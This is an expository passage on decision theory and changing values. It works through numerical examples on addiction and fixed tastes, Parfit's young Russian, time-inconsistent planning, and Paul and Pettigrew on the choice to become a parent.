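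A smoker who quits is a good test case for the three models. *Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher, Lascarides and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman who likes smoking but also wants a peaceful life without her friends' nagging. She decides that peace matters more and stops, although she still craves cigarettes. After some months without them, the craving has turned into an aversion. Her beliefs are the same as before, so the paper counts this as a change in an intrinsic preference. Generalized conditioning can represent that change directly. The other two models need a change of belief, and there doesn't seem to be one.

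Stigler and Becker's model doesn't easily explain why a former smoker would find cigarettes disgusting either. Months without smoking might restore the stock that years of smoking ran down, so that a cigarette again gives a full unit of calm. But then the woman in the earlier example would go back to smoking four a day rather than find cigarettes disgusting. To explain her disgust while keeping tastes fixed, one would have to add another commodity, perhaps "freshness", that each cigarette reduces more for someone who has stopped smoking than for a regular smoker.

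### Could any change be explained this way?

Adding "freshness" is suspiciously easy. If one can always add a commodity, a stock or a finer description of the options, no behaviour could count against fixed tastes. Callahan (2001), an opinion piece that borrows the 1977 paper's title, points out that a man who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would ordinarily say that his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could say instead that he now produces more "ice-cream pleasure" from vanilla, but it isn't clear what he would learn from that description.

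Choices about hours of music and cigarettes can't separate the effect of the stock from the effect of the taste, much as Anna's and Beth's choices of menu couldn't separate probability from value. With a skill of 2, t hours of listening are worth 4√(2t) to the music lover, or √2 × 4√t. So a woman whose skill has doubled and a woman whose skill is unchanged but who values every amount of appreciation 1.41 times as much will value any number of hours equally and make the same choices about them at any price. Similarly, when each cigarette gives the smoker a quarter of the calm it used to, she makes exactly the same choices as a woman for whom cigarettes work as well as ever and who wants calm in such a way that each further cigarette is worth four times as much.

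Stigler and Becker partly concede the point. They call their own hypothesis "trivial", since it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as they can, and they say they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables in the production function. They think the translation is worthwhile because the effects of prices and incomes follow known laws (people buy less of something when its price rises), whereas a change of taste could lead to anything. But nobody can observe the shadow price of euphoria, and Bradley replies that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace.

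One way to make the thesis less empty is to measure the skill separately, for instance by testing whether the music lover can now recognize a theme when it returns in another key. If her listening hours rise only after she does better on such tests, and also rise for other people who take lessons in listening, the skill explanation has some evidence that doesn't come from her choices. Evidence can also count against the thesis. Heroin acts on the brain, and a person's preferences presumably depend on the state of her brain. The claim that heroin leaves all her basic preferences unchanged is therefore a claim about how the drug works, and it needs support from outside economics.

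### Smoking less before the price goes up

A theory of fixed tastes can also risk being wrong by specifying one utility function and predicting something that other theories don't. Becker and Kevin Murphy did this with their theory of rational addiction, in which an addict considers how today's consumption will affect her later.

A small example shows what this predicts. Suppose a woman will smoke for two years, x cigarettes a day in the first and y in the second. Her smoking is worth 10x − x²/2 to her in the first year and

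10y − y²/2 + xy/2 − 6x

in the second, before she pays for it. The term xy/2 is the addiction: each daily cigarette in the first year makes each one in the second worth half a unit more. The term −6x is the harm that the first year's smoking does her in the second. Cigarettes cost 2 each.

If she looks ahead, she smokes 8 a day in the first year and 12 a day in the second. At those amounts, the harm from one more cigarette in the first year is 6, and the extra enjoyment it adds to the second year is 12 × 1/2 = 6, so the two cancel out. A woman with the same tastes who never thinks about next year therefore also smokes 8 a day and then 12. Now the government announces that the price will rise to 5 next year.

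| | Price stays at 2 | Announced rise to 5 in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who looks ahead | 8, then 12 | 6, then 8 |
| Woman who doesn't | 8, then 12 | 8, then 9 |

The woman who looks ahead cuts down before the price rises. Smoking this year would make next year's smoking more enjoyable, but she will smoke less next year because of the price, so the added enjoyment no longer makes up for the harm. The other woman cuts down only when the price rises. The example also shows why a response to a price rise can grow with time. If the rise had come as a surprise in the second year, the first woman would have cut down only to 9 cigarettes a day. With a year's notice, she cuts down to 8.

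Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested the theory on cigarette data and reported that smoking responds more to price in the long run than in the short run, as the theory predicts. Stigler and Becker's account of harmful addiction, by contrast, led them to expect that a tax would do little to reduce addicts' use.

But a good test of the theory should fail when there is no addiction, and Auld and Grootendorst found that the same kind of test makes milk look addictive. This could happen in a town that drinks a little less milk every year because it has fewer children, so that sales go from 100 to 98 to 96. Sales in the year before and the year after would then predict sales in the year between very well. A statistician who expects addicts to be influenced by their past consumption and their plans for the future would find this pattern, although nobody in the town has planned anything. Cigarette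 sales also change slowly, for many reasons, so finding the pattern in them is weak evidence of rational addiction.

An announced tax would be a cleaner test, because researchers would know when people heard about it. Researchers would still have to count cigarettes smoked rather than cigarettes sold, because smokers who expect the price to rise may stock up first.

If a well-run test found that smokers did cut down in advance, it would show that they look ahead, but not that their tastes are fixed, since both women in the table have the same fixed tastes. The term xy/2 could equally be read as a change of values, in which smoking this year makes a woman want cigarettes more next year. If she expects this and gives her later wants the same weight as her present ones, she will choose the same numbers. Becker and Murphy's theory has content because it specifies how past smoking, present smoking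 and foresight fit together, and calling the tastes fixed adds nothing to its predictions.

### Fixed tastes without learning

It is easy to slide from "her values stayed the same" to "so she must have learned something". The music lover shows why this doesn't follow. In the example, she knows from the start how much her skill will improve. In the first year she can already say that eight hours a week of music in the second will be worth 16 to her. When the second year comes, she finds out nothing that she didn't expect, and she has no states to exclude. Training changed what an hour of music does for her, and a model in which learning means ruling out states has no more to say about this than about a runner whose legs get stronger. (Callard thinks that a person who learns to love music comes to value something new, which would be a different kind of change again.)

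In the experiment by Delaney and colleagues, subjects bought fictional fruits, and buying a fruit revealed its value without changing it. The subjects and the music lover both change their choices while their values stay fixed, but only the subjects learned what something was worth to them.

The same person can do both. Suppose the music lover doesn't know whether she has a good ear. If she does, her skill will double by next year, and her listening will then be worth 8 to her after subtracting the value of her time. If she doesn't, her skill will stay at 1 and her listening will be worth 4, as it is this year. She thinks the two are equally likely, so she expects next year's listening to be worth 6. The increase from 4 to 6 is the average effect of training, and she can foresee it without violating the martingale condition, because this year's listening and next year's are different options.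 After a few months of practice she finds out which kind of ear she has, and her estimate for next year moves from 6 to either 8 or 4. This change in her estimate is learning, and she couldn't have predicted its direction.

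## The young Russian: a change of values foreseen

The music lover knew in her first year that she would listen to more music in her second, and had no reason to mind. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who is deeply troubled by a change he foresees in himself. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard her husband as "his corrupted later self".

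Parfit's Russian thinks his ideals may fade, but to keep the sums simple, suppose he is certain they will be gone by the time he inherits. Let giving the land away be worth 10 by his current values and −10 by his later values, and let keeping it be worth 0 by both.

### One state, two ratings

The young Russian resolves no uncertainty between his first rating and his second. He already knows how much land there is, how poor the peasants are and what sort of man he will become. The rain forecast lowered the picnic's expected value by ruling out states, but the Russian considers the same single state before and after the change, and the value he assigns to it goes from 10 to −10.

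The martingale condition, which depends on fixed per-state values, therefore fails. It requires his present rating of 10 to equal the average of the ratings he may hold later, but he expects only one later rating, −10.

He doesn't have to be certain that his ideals will fade for this to happen. If he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they will, his average later rating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, which is still below his current rating of 10. For someone who expects only to learn, the average later rating can't differ from the current one.

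### Before the change

The young man can still use the model to make a good decision. "If nothing stops me, I will keep the land" is a fact about the world, so he can include it in his state, just as the person choosing a home included whether the boat was seaworthy. If he signs the document and his wife keeps her promise, the peasants get the land, which is worth 10 to him. If he doesn't sign, his older self keeps it, which is worth 0 to him. So he signs, and he would give up anything worth less than 10 to have the document drawn up.

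The same method covers less certain cases. If his ideals have a one-in-ten chance of fading, an unsigned plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and signing the document adds only 1. If his ideals are sure to fade but he is only 70 percent confident that his wife will keep her promise, signing is worth 7.

The −10 does not appear in these sums. He uses his older self's values to predict what his older self will do, and his present values to judge whether it would be good. The woman who kept cake off tomorrow's menu likewise used her appetite to predict what she would eat, not to judge whether she should eat it.

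### After the change

In middle age he rates the gift at −10. According to the model, he should then ask his wife to revoke the document, and he should give up anything worth less than 10 to persuade her. The model's advice is coherent at both ages, but the model has no step that leads from the young man's valuation to the older man's. Because it has only one state, no evidence could change the gift's expected value. Someone has to replace the old number, and Bradley's generalized conditioning permits this but gives no reason for doing it.

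We can't avoid the deletion by supposing that the Russian has had a single utility function all his life, on which land reform counts for a lot in youth and property counts for more later. The young man doesn't choose by that function. The land will change hands in the later part of his life, when the gift's value on that function is −10, so he would not sign the document if he followed it.

Parfit's own suggestion is to treat the young man and the older one as successive selves. Each self then has fixed values, as the model requires, and the change of values becomes a conflict between two selves, one of whom acts first.

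He reaches this view by asking how the wife could still owe it to her husband to refuse him. If you promise never to give me cigarettes and I later beg for one, you can refuse because addiction has clouded my judgement. But the wife thinks her husband's judgement is sound. The wording of the promise doesn't explain her obligation either. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. So if the wife is not released, the man asking must in some sense not be the man she promised.

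Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the view also undermines the document. On Parfit's own account, one self's promise doesn't commit another, so the young man has no right to sign away what a later self will inherit. The wife will also have changed over some twenty years, perhaps so much that she is no longer the person who promised. And the husband has lost his ideals but kept many of his memories, projects and character traits. She made her promise to all of him, so he may keep some right to release her from it. Beck also argues that if losing one's ideals is like dying, the woman is now a widow and can't give the wife's consent that the document requires.

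These objections are mainly about promises, and a decision theorist could set them aside. The more serious problem for the theory is that Parfit admits there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. If we count a new self whenever someone's values change, then by definition nobody's values ever change, but the Russian's wife still has to decide what to do when he asks.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed planners

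Economists met the same difficulty in a less dramatic form while studying how people spend their savings. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who chooses the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods over time. Strotz argues that if this person is free to reconsider the plan, he generally won't keep to it, even if he correctly predicted his later desires and means.

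The cause is how he discounts the future. The weight he gives to a pleasure can depend on the calendar date, as when he looks forward to champagne on his birthday, or on how far away the pleasure is. Suppose he counts an immediate pleasure at full value, one a year away at half and one two years away at 0.4. In 1956 he compares a party worth 10 in 1957 with a better one worth 15 in 1958. Their discounted values are 5 and 6, so he plans to wait. In 1957 the values are 10 and 7.5, so he has the party at once. He has learned nothing except the date, which he could have worked out in advance.

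Strotz proves that a person will keep to all his plans only if each year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, for example to a half and then to a quarter. With those weights, the earlier party is worth 5 and the later one 3.75 when he values them in 1956, and 10 and 7.5 when he values them in 1957, so he prefers the earlier party both times.

This man hasn't lost any ideals, and he follows the same discounting rule all his life. He is closer than the Russian to what economists usually mean by changing utility functions. Shefrin (2025) explains that they typically mean people appear to change their minds over time, for instance by putting something off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. But both men have to plan for a later self who will disagree.

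A person who doesn't notice the problem will typically become what Strotz calls a "spendthrift", who keeps making plans and abandoning them. One who does notice can bind himself to a plan in advance, even if he has to give something up to do so. Otherwise he can treat his future disobedience as one more limit on what is possible, like his budget, and choose the best plan he will actually carry out.

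The economist Peter Hammond distinguished these responses in a 1976 paper on changing tastes, using the example of a potential addict. The man would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become an addict. He knows that once he has tried it, he will prefer carrying on to stopping. A naive planner tries the drug, intending to stop, and ends up addicted. A sophisticated planner sees that he wouldn't stop, so he rules out that plan and never tries the drug. A committed planner can have his first choice if a clinic will lock him in after the first dose.

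The Russian could be any of these. Suppose the estate must be surveyed before he can hand it over, and he can now afford either the survey or a village school, which is worth 3 to him, but not both. If he is naive, he pays for the survey expecting 10 and gets 0. If he is sophisticated but can't bind himself, he builds the school and gets 3. If he can bind himself, he signs the document, pays for the survey and gets 10.

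Only the naive Russian makes a mistake, and it is a factual one about what he will do. Expected-value theory can correct it without any new principle, but it can't determine whose values should prevail. All three planners judge by the values they have when they plan. Strotz allows the older man to judge by his current values too, saying that it isn't rational to keep following a plan merely because it was once the best one. By that standard, the middle-aged Russian is right to ask for his land back.

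### Should he already want what he will want?

Perhaps the young man is at fault for valuing the gift so highly when he knows that he will come to hate it. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, takes a maxim from the singer Edith Piaf, who famously regretted nothing, and proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He formulates this as a principle called Desire Reflection. It requires the desirability of an option now to equal the average desirability that one expects it to have later:

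D_now(A) = E_now[D_later(A)].

This is the martingale condition again, now as a requirement for being rational. The Russian violates it, because the left side of the equation is 10 and the right side is −10.

The principle allows people to foresee changes in their tastes. The published version of *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (Arntzenius 2008) gives the example of a person who prefers the taste of bananas today and knows that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. Her preferences satisfy the principle as long as she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch. The principle rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning one will want an orange. The Russian is in this same position with regard to the land.

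But it is hard to see why he should give in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Desire Reflection*, discusses the parallel principle for beliefs, that a person should believe now what she expects to believe later. If you know that a blow to the head will leave you convinced tomorrow that the Earth is flat, you have no reason to think so today. Schwarz says that the principle for desires needs the same exception, and is plausible only if one's desires will change in response to relevant evidence. The philosopher James Joyce, in slides for a talk on the probabilities of acts, states a version called "Weak Desire Reflection", which covers only desires that change solely through conditioning on evidence.

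With the restriction, Desire Reflection doesn't apply to the young Russian, so he doesn't violate it. That seems right, but the principle then contributes little. The older man may say that he has grown up, while the younger man thinks his older self has been corrupted. To know whether the principle applies, we would first have to settle whether the older man learned anything.

Schwarz also gives a counterexample in which nobody's values change. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1, which gives her a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01 percent chance of winning. Buying is clearly better, and not buying is worth about 10 cents.

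Mary later forgets whether she bought a ticket, and then learns whether she won. If she won, she hopes she didn't buy one, since she would then be up $1,000 instead of $999. If she lost, she also hopes she didn't, since she would have saved a dollar. Suppose she is confident at the start that she will buy a ticket. She then expects that "I didn't buy a ticket" will later be worth $1,000 to her with a probability of a half, and nothing otherwise, an average of about $500. Its present value to her is only 10 cents, yet Schwarz can find no mistake in her attitudes or her decisions. So Mary should buy the ticket even though she is certain to hope afterwards that she didn't.

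The martingale condition doesn't apply to Mary, because her choice is evidence about what she will learn. Buying a ticket makes winning much more likely. This exception doesn't apply to the Russian, because his ideals will fade whether or not he signs.

Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, also disagrees with Arntzenius about how much a foreseen regret should count. He discusses cases in which a person seems bound to regret whichever option she picks, and argues that the trouble comes from making her choose before she has used all her information about what her options would cause. This helps someone whose regret would come from information she could have used earlier, but not the young Russian, who has already used all the information he has.

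### A pill that passes

The martingale condition can also hold when somebody's values change and he learns nothing. Suppose another landowner rates giving his estate to the peasants at 5 and giving it to a hospital at 4. He knows everything relevant about both. A pill will change how much he cares about peasants, and afterwards he is equally likely to rate the first gift at 10 or at 0. The average of these possible ratings is 5, the same as his current rating, so the condition holds. But he rules out no states and learns nothing about the peasants.

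A landowner might also rate the two gifts at 5 and 4, but not know whether the peasants want to farm the land. The first gift is worth 10 to him if they do and 0 if they don't, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Tomorrow he will learn from a letter which is true. His rating will then go from 5 to 10 or 0, with the same chances as the young Russian's, so a record of the two men's ratings would show no difference between them.

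By their present values, the second landowner gains from the letter, while the first loses from the pill. With the letter, the second landowner will give to the peasants if they want the land and to the hospital if they don't. By his present values this is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, compared with 5 if he has to choose today, so the letter is worth 2 to him. With the pill, the first landowner is also equally likely to give to the peasants or the hospital. But by his present values a gift to the peasants is worth 5 whatever the pill does to him, so his prospects are worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. He would give up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid taking the pill.

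Schwarz discusses a stricter form of desire reflection that also distinguishes the two men. It applies to each possible later rating separately: on the supposition that you will later rate an option at x, you should rate it at x now. For the man with the letter, giving the land to the peasants and rating this at 10 tomorrow means that the peasants want to farm, and he already values such a gift at 10. For the man with the pill, it means only that his feelings have changed. The peasants are the same as before, so he still values the gift at 5. Mary passes the stricter test because, if she doesn't buy a ticket and later rates this at $1,000, she has won without paying, which she values at $1,000 from the start. The Russian fails it because he rates the gift at 10 even on the supposition that he will later rate it at −10.

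The stricter condition gives the right answer in all four cases, unlike the averaged one, but it requires more information. An observer has to ask someone beforehand how she would rate an option combined with each change of heart, and can't rely only on a list of how she rated the option on successive days.

### Hanson's doubt

Hanson doubted that the difference between learning values and changing them matters much, since "we would not change what we do that much". For some choices he is right. Once the Russian is middle-aged and wants his land, he will ask for it back whether he came to want it by learning or by losing his ideals. But the difference matters to people who have to act before the change or decide how much respect someone else's change deserves.

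To see how much, suppose the young Russian could learn whether the peasants would keep the land. He now thinks there is a 3/4 chance that they would keep it and farm it, in which case the gift is worth 20 to him. There is a 1/4 chance that moneylenders would soon take it and leave the peasants worse off, in which case the gift is worth −20. The average is still 10. Suppose also that he can leave himself free to revoke the document, have his wife always refuse consent, or ask her to consent only if he brings her bad news about the peasants. The table shows how much each arrangement is worth by the values he has when he signs.

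| Arrangement | He learns what would happen to the peasants | His ideals fade | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can revoke freely | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| His wife always refuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| His wife consents only to bad news about the peasants | 15 | 10 | 15 |

In the first column, his ideals last and he learns whether the gift would do good or harm. If he is free to revoke the gift, he makes it when it would do good and cancels it when it would do harm, which is worth 3/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 0 = 15. Binding himself loses 5, because he can no longer use what he learns. In the second column, he learns nothing and loses his ideals, so if he is free to revoke the gift, he cancels it and loses all 10. He should therefore stay free to revoke if he expects to learn, but bind himself if he expects to lose his ideals, even though he values the gift at 10 today in both cases.

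Parfit's Russian asks for the promise in the second row, which covers any change of mind. He would do at least as well in every column with the promise in the third row, provided that his wife can tell whether he changed his mind because he learned bad news or because he lost his ideals.

Hanson's remarks also suggest that individuals treat the two kinds of change very differently, but that societies often don't. On Minds Almost Meeting, he said that he mostly hears about changes in values from people who want to prevent them, such as those who worry that the values of future machines will drift away from human ones. He writes in Overcoming Bias that people fear being lied to, but fear mind control far more. Whole communities, he says, are much less careful and copy the values of prestigious people almost without restraint.

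Individuals don't resist every change of value either. Hanson said that if he liked chocolate and academics disapproved of people who like chocolate, he might be glad to like strawberry instead, because he would be just as admirable and enjoy his life just as much. He would lose nothing by his present values, since he wants only to like what he eats. The young Russian, however, wants the peasants to have the land, and his future self won't give it to them. A prospective parent faces the harder question of how to weigh the wishes of past and future selves when neither should obviously prevail.

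If the husband knows that his wife will listen only to news about the peasants, he has a strong reason to bring her some. He may even believe it, since a man who no longer wants to give his land away can easily persuade himself that the peasants would only lose it. She can ask whether the same news would have led the young man she married to tear up the document himself. Checking that the news is true is not enough, because her husband might have wanted the land back without it.

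## The prospective parent: learning and change together

The young Russian already knew what it meant to own land and to give it away. A woman deciding whether to have her first child may not know what being a parent is like, and may also expect it to change what she cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed such choices in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, with parenthood as her main example.

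Couples usually imagine life with a child, imagine life without one, and pick whichever seems better. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can do this rationally. To compare expected values, a woman needs a number for how good having a child would be for her. Paul thinks this number depends largely on what it is like to have one's own child, which she can't know beforehand. Paul compares her to the neuroscientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, and can't tell whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Looking after a niece doesn't help the woman either, in Paul's view, because it is too unlike carrying, bearing and raising a child of her own. Paul concludes that there is no number she can reasonably enter, and that choosing to remain childless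 is no more rational than choosing to have a child.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what only that experience could teach, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anybody's life, whereas having a child is usually transformative in both ways. Crockett's (2026) definition in the encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* links the two effects closely, because the new knowledge is what changes the person, but the model still has to treat them separately.

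### What she learns and what she comes to want

Suppose the woman now rates remaining childless at 6 and having a child at 2. (Paul would deny that she can give the second number, but let us grant it for now.) The 2 is the average value of two equally likely states. In one, parenthood is mostly joyful and worth 5 to her by her present values. In the other, it is mostly exhausting and worth −1. If having the child only taught her which state was true, her rating would move from 2 to either 5 or −1.

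Suppose that having a child will also make her care much more about being a parent, which adds 7 to its value in both states. Her later rating will be 12 or 6, with an average of 9. She will also come to rate a childless life at 1.

Ruling out states explains why she might end up at 12 instead of 6. It can't explain why the average rises from 2 to 9, because under the martingale condition, learning alone would leave the average at 2. It also doesn't explain why her rating of childlessness falls, since she already knew what that was like.

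Parents often say that they discovered how much a child was worth. If that is literally true, a woman who expects to make the discovery should already rate having a child at 9. If instead she foresees the higher rating but has no reason to share it now, she is in the Russian's position. Paul mentions that having a child may turn a negative value into a positive one by changing the parent's preferences, and says there is sociological evidence that this happens.

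### A number for an experience she hasn't had

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018; published as a book in 2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes that he had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He starts his reply to Paul by treating a person's uncertainty about her own utilities like her uncertainty about the weather, as we did in the mushroom example.

Paul had already considered a version of this approach, in which one state is "Vegemite tastes delicious" and another is "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She answered that these labels don't supply the values, because one would have to taste Vegemite to know how intense the delight or disgust would be. Pettigrew avoids this problem by putting the number into the state. The state "being a parent is worth 3 to me" sets the value at 3, even if the prospective parent has no idea what being a parent is like.

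The woman still needs probabilities for these states, and Pettigrew suggests that she get them by asking parents. They can't tell her what parenthood is like, but they can tell her how much they value it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, also argue that one can estimate the value of such an experience without having had it. In Pettigrew's simplified example, 10 percent of parents rate being a parent at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If she thinks she is equally likely to be like any of them, the expected value is

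0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If remaining childless is worth 0 on this scale, she should remain childless, even though seven in ten parents rate being a parent above 0.

She would gain a lot from knowing in advance which group she belongs to. She would then have the child only if it was worth 3 or 10 to her, and her expected value would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. But if Paul is right, she can find out for certain only by having the child. The woman with the mushrooms could eat one plate to learn whether to accept the next. A parent can't undo having her first child, though she can use what she learns to decide about a second.

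Another problem with the testimony is that it comes from people who are already parents. A parent who rates parenthood at 10 may be having an easy time by the standards she always had, or she may have come to love things that used to bore her. Her rating indicates how the woman might rate parenthood later, but not how much it is worth by the values the woman has now. Pettigrew sets changes of value aside in this calculation and deals with them separately.

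### Whose ratings count

Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks a person should maximize expected utility by her current beliefs and current utilities. On this view, the woman, with ratings of 6 and 2, would remain childless, however happy she would have been as a parent.

Pettigrew objects that her later self would have a complaint. In a blog post, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the current self makes decisions for a while and then hands over to the next. He treats beliefs and values differently. The woman may use her current beliefs for everyone, because all her selves want accurate beliefs and hers are the best available attempt at them. But her selves have no such shared goal in what they value, so he proposes a weighted average of their utilities.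 An option a is then worth

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + …],

where P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks state s is if she chooses a, each U is one self's rating, and the weights α sum to one.

In the simplest version of this, her present self and the parent she may become each rate both options, and their ratings have equal weight. Having a child is worth (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 and remaining childless is worth (6 + 1) / 2 = 3.5, so she should have the child.

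Pettigrew's own rule gives a different answer, because it averages each outcome only over the selves who exist in that outcome. If the woman remains childless, the parent who would rate that life at 1 never exists. Assuming that her values then stay the same, her present and later selves both rate it at 6, so remaining childless scores 6 and becoming a parent scores 5.5. A third possibility is to let every possible self rate both options, including the later self who remained childless, in which case the options tie.

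| Whose ratings count equally | Having a child | Remaining childless |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self and the parent, on both options | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the selves who exist in each outcome | 5.5 | 6 |
| Her present self, the parent and the later childless self, on both options | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Another of Pettigrew's examples gives some support to his rule. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She much prefers to wait, but if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had it to having had any other. Suppose she now rates conceiving at once at 2 and waiting at 8, and whichever child she has, she will later rate having that child at 10 and having the other at 0. If we average only her present ratings and those of the mother of the child at risk,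 conceiving at once scores 6 and waiting scores 4. This terrible result comes from leaving out the mother of the other child, who would love hers just as much. Under Pettigrew's rule, waiting scores 9 and conceiving at once scores 6.

He doesn't require equal weights. His example is Aneri, who can join the police or work in conservation. She rates police work at 3 now but would come to rate it at 10 if she joined, because people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. She rates conservation work at 5 and would continue to. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than 5 when α is below 5/7. By the same calculation, the woman should have a child if she gives her present self a weight below 3/7.

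Expected-value theory doesn't determine the right weights. Pettigrew compares them to moral obligations. In the blog post, he says he must give some weight to future selves because his choices affect them, and perhaps some to past selves if they made sacrifices for him. He admits that this leaves a lot of leeway, so it can be rational to adopt a child that one doesn't currently want.

Changing the weights over time would also bring back a problem from Strotz's work on saving. If the woman uses the same weights all her life, her averages give each state a fixed value, and she can learn by ruling out states as usual. But Pettigrew allows the current self to count for a bit more. Suppose the deciding self gets a weight of 0.7. Having the child is then worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 before the birth and 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9 afterwards. The value she gives the same life rises by 2.8, although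 she foresaw both selves' ratings from the start.

### The same preferences in smaller numbers

These averages assume that the woman's and the parent's utilities are on the same scale. The usual way of measuring utility, which Pettigrew traces to Ramsey and to von Neumann and Morgenstern, doesn't guarantee this. It uses gambles, as we did to explain the −5 for mushrooms, but it lets us choose any two numbers for a person's worst and best outcomes, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water.

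So we can divide all the parent's numbers by 5 without misrepresenting any of her preferences. She then rates having a child at 1.8 and remaining childless at 0.2. In the simplest version of the average, having a child is now worth (2 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.9 and remaining childless (6 + 0.2) / 2 = 3.1. Before the division, having a child came out ahead, 5.5 to 3.5. Now remaining childless does, although neither self would choose differently in any situation.

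Pettigrew's own rule also depends on where the zero of the parent's utility scale is set. If we add 10 to her original utilities, they become 19 and 11. In the simplest version, both options gain 5, and having a child still scores 2 more than remaining childless. Under Pettigrew's rule, the parent rates only the outcome in which she exists, so having a child rises from 5.5 to (2 + 19) / 2 = 10.5, while remaining childless stays at 6. Pettigrew therefore needs a way to fix both the unit and the zero.

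He first considers a proposal by the economist John Harsanyi for comparing different people. Someone who knows Ben and Camille well asks whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another, and her answers put both of them on one scale. To use this method, the woman would have to ask whether she would rather be herself losing her job or her future self watching her child lose a job. This requires her to imagine being a parent, which Paul says she can't do.

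An easier method would be to give everyone's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. If having a child and remaining childless were the only outcomes, the two selves would give opposite ratings of 0 and 1, and the simplest average would always be a tie. Pettigrew objects that this rule makes utilities depend on how much a person can imagine. He describes a man, Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome and gets a 0, which raises his utility for a lemon ice cream even though imagining the torture doesn't make the ice cream any better.

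In the mushroom example, we fixed the scale with a favourite cheese that was worth 10 whether or not the woman liked mushrooms. Jacob Ross has proposed a similar method for comparing moral theories, using outcomes on which the theories agree. Pettigrew argues that chocolate and vanilla ice cream can't serve as fixed points for a new parent, even though she presumably likes them as much as she ever did. His reason is that utilities belong primarily to complete outcomes. She eats her ice cream in a life with or without a child, and her rating of every such life has changed.

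The amount that chocolate adds to a life compared with vanilla may have stayed the same, and if so, it fixes the unit. If chocolate used to add 0.1 and adds only 0.02 on the scale where the parent's ratings are 1.8 and 0.2, we should multiply her numbers by 5, which restores the 9 and the 1. In the simplest version of the average, fixing the unit is enough to decide in favor of having the child. Pettigrew's rule also needs a fixed zero, which this comparison doesn't provide.

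His solution is to compare the change in a person's rating of one outcome with the gap between her ratings of two outcomes. Suppose that before the birth she rated a childless life with her own restaurant at 9 and having a child at 2. As a parent, she might judge that her rating of having a child has risen by exactly the old gap between the two, which makes her new rating 9. A similar judgement about how far her rating of the childless life has fallen gives it a new rating of 1. These two numbers fix the unit and the zero of her new scale.

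Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons, because they don't have to sense how strong a desire is in absolute terms. That seems fair for a parent with a good memory, but the woman has to decide before she becomes a parent. She can ask parents how much their ratings changed, though they may misremember how they used to feel. She also has to compare their scales with her own. Strohmaier and Messerli report Isaacs's objection that ordinary utilities don't contain the information needed to average across different utility functions. Pettigrew has to add this information, and the woman's choice can depend on what he adds.

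### Leaving oneself out of the decision

Paul also objects to relying on other people's testimony, even if it yields usable numbers. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one solely because she reads that parents are on average less satisfied with their lives. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but has one because the statistics in her version of the story favour it. Paul finds both decisions bizarre because Sally and Anne ignore their own feelings about the most personal choice they will make. In a passage from her 2014 book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul says that people who choose like this no longer own their decisions and face a future "determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

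Pettigrew answers that Sally uses the statistics about other parents' experience because they are evidence about her own utilities for being a parent. He contrasts her with someone who settles a moral question by following society's norms because she can't decide what she thinks, or lacks the courage to act on it. Sally's case differs because the norms aren't evidence about that person's own values.

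I think Pettigrew is right about this, and his answer also allows Sally's feelings to count. She can look at parents who had always wanted children, and if they are happier than other parents, her longing for a child raises the expected value of having one. Paul replies that psychologists don't yet have data detailed enough for predictions this specific. She suspects that more data would help only up to a point, because Sally would still have to know which group she would end up in. In Paul (2019), *Reply to Symposiasts*, she again says that the decision is missing the value of the experience.

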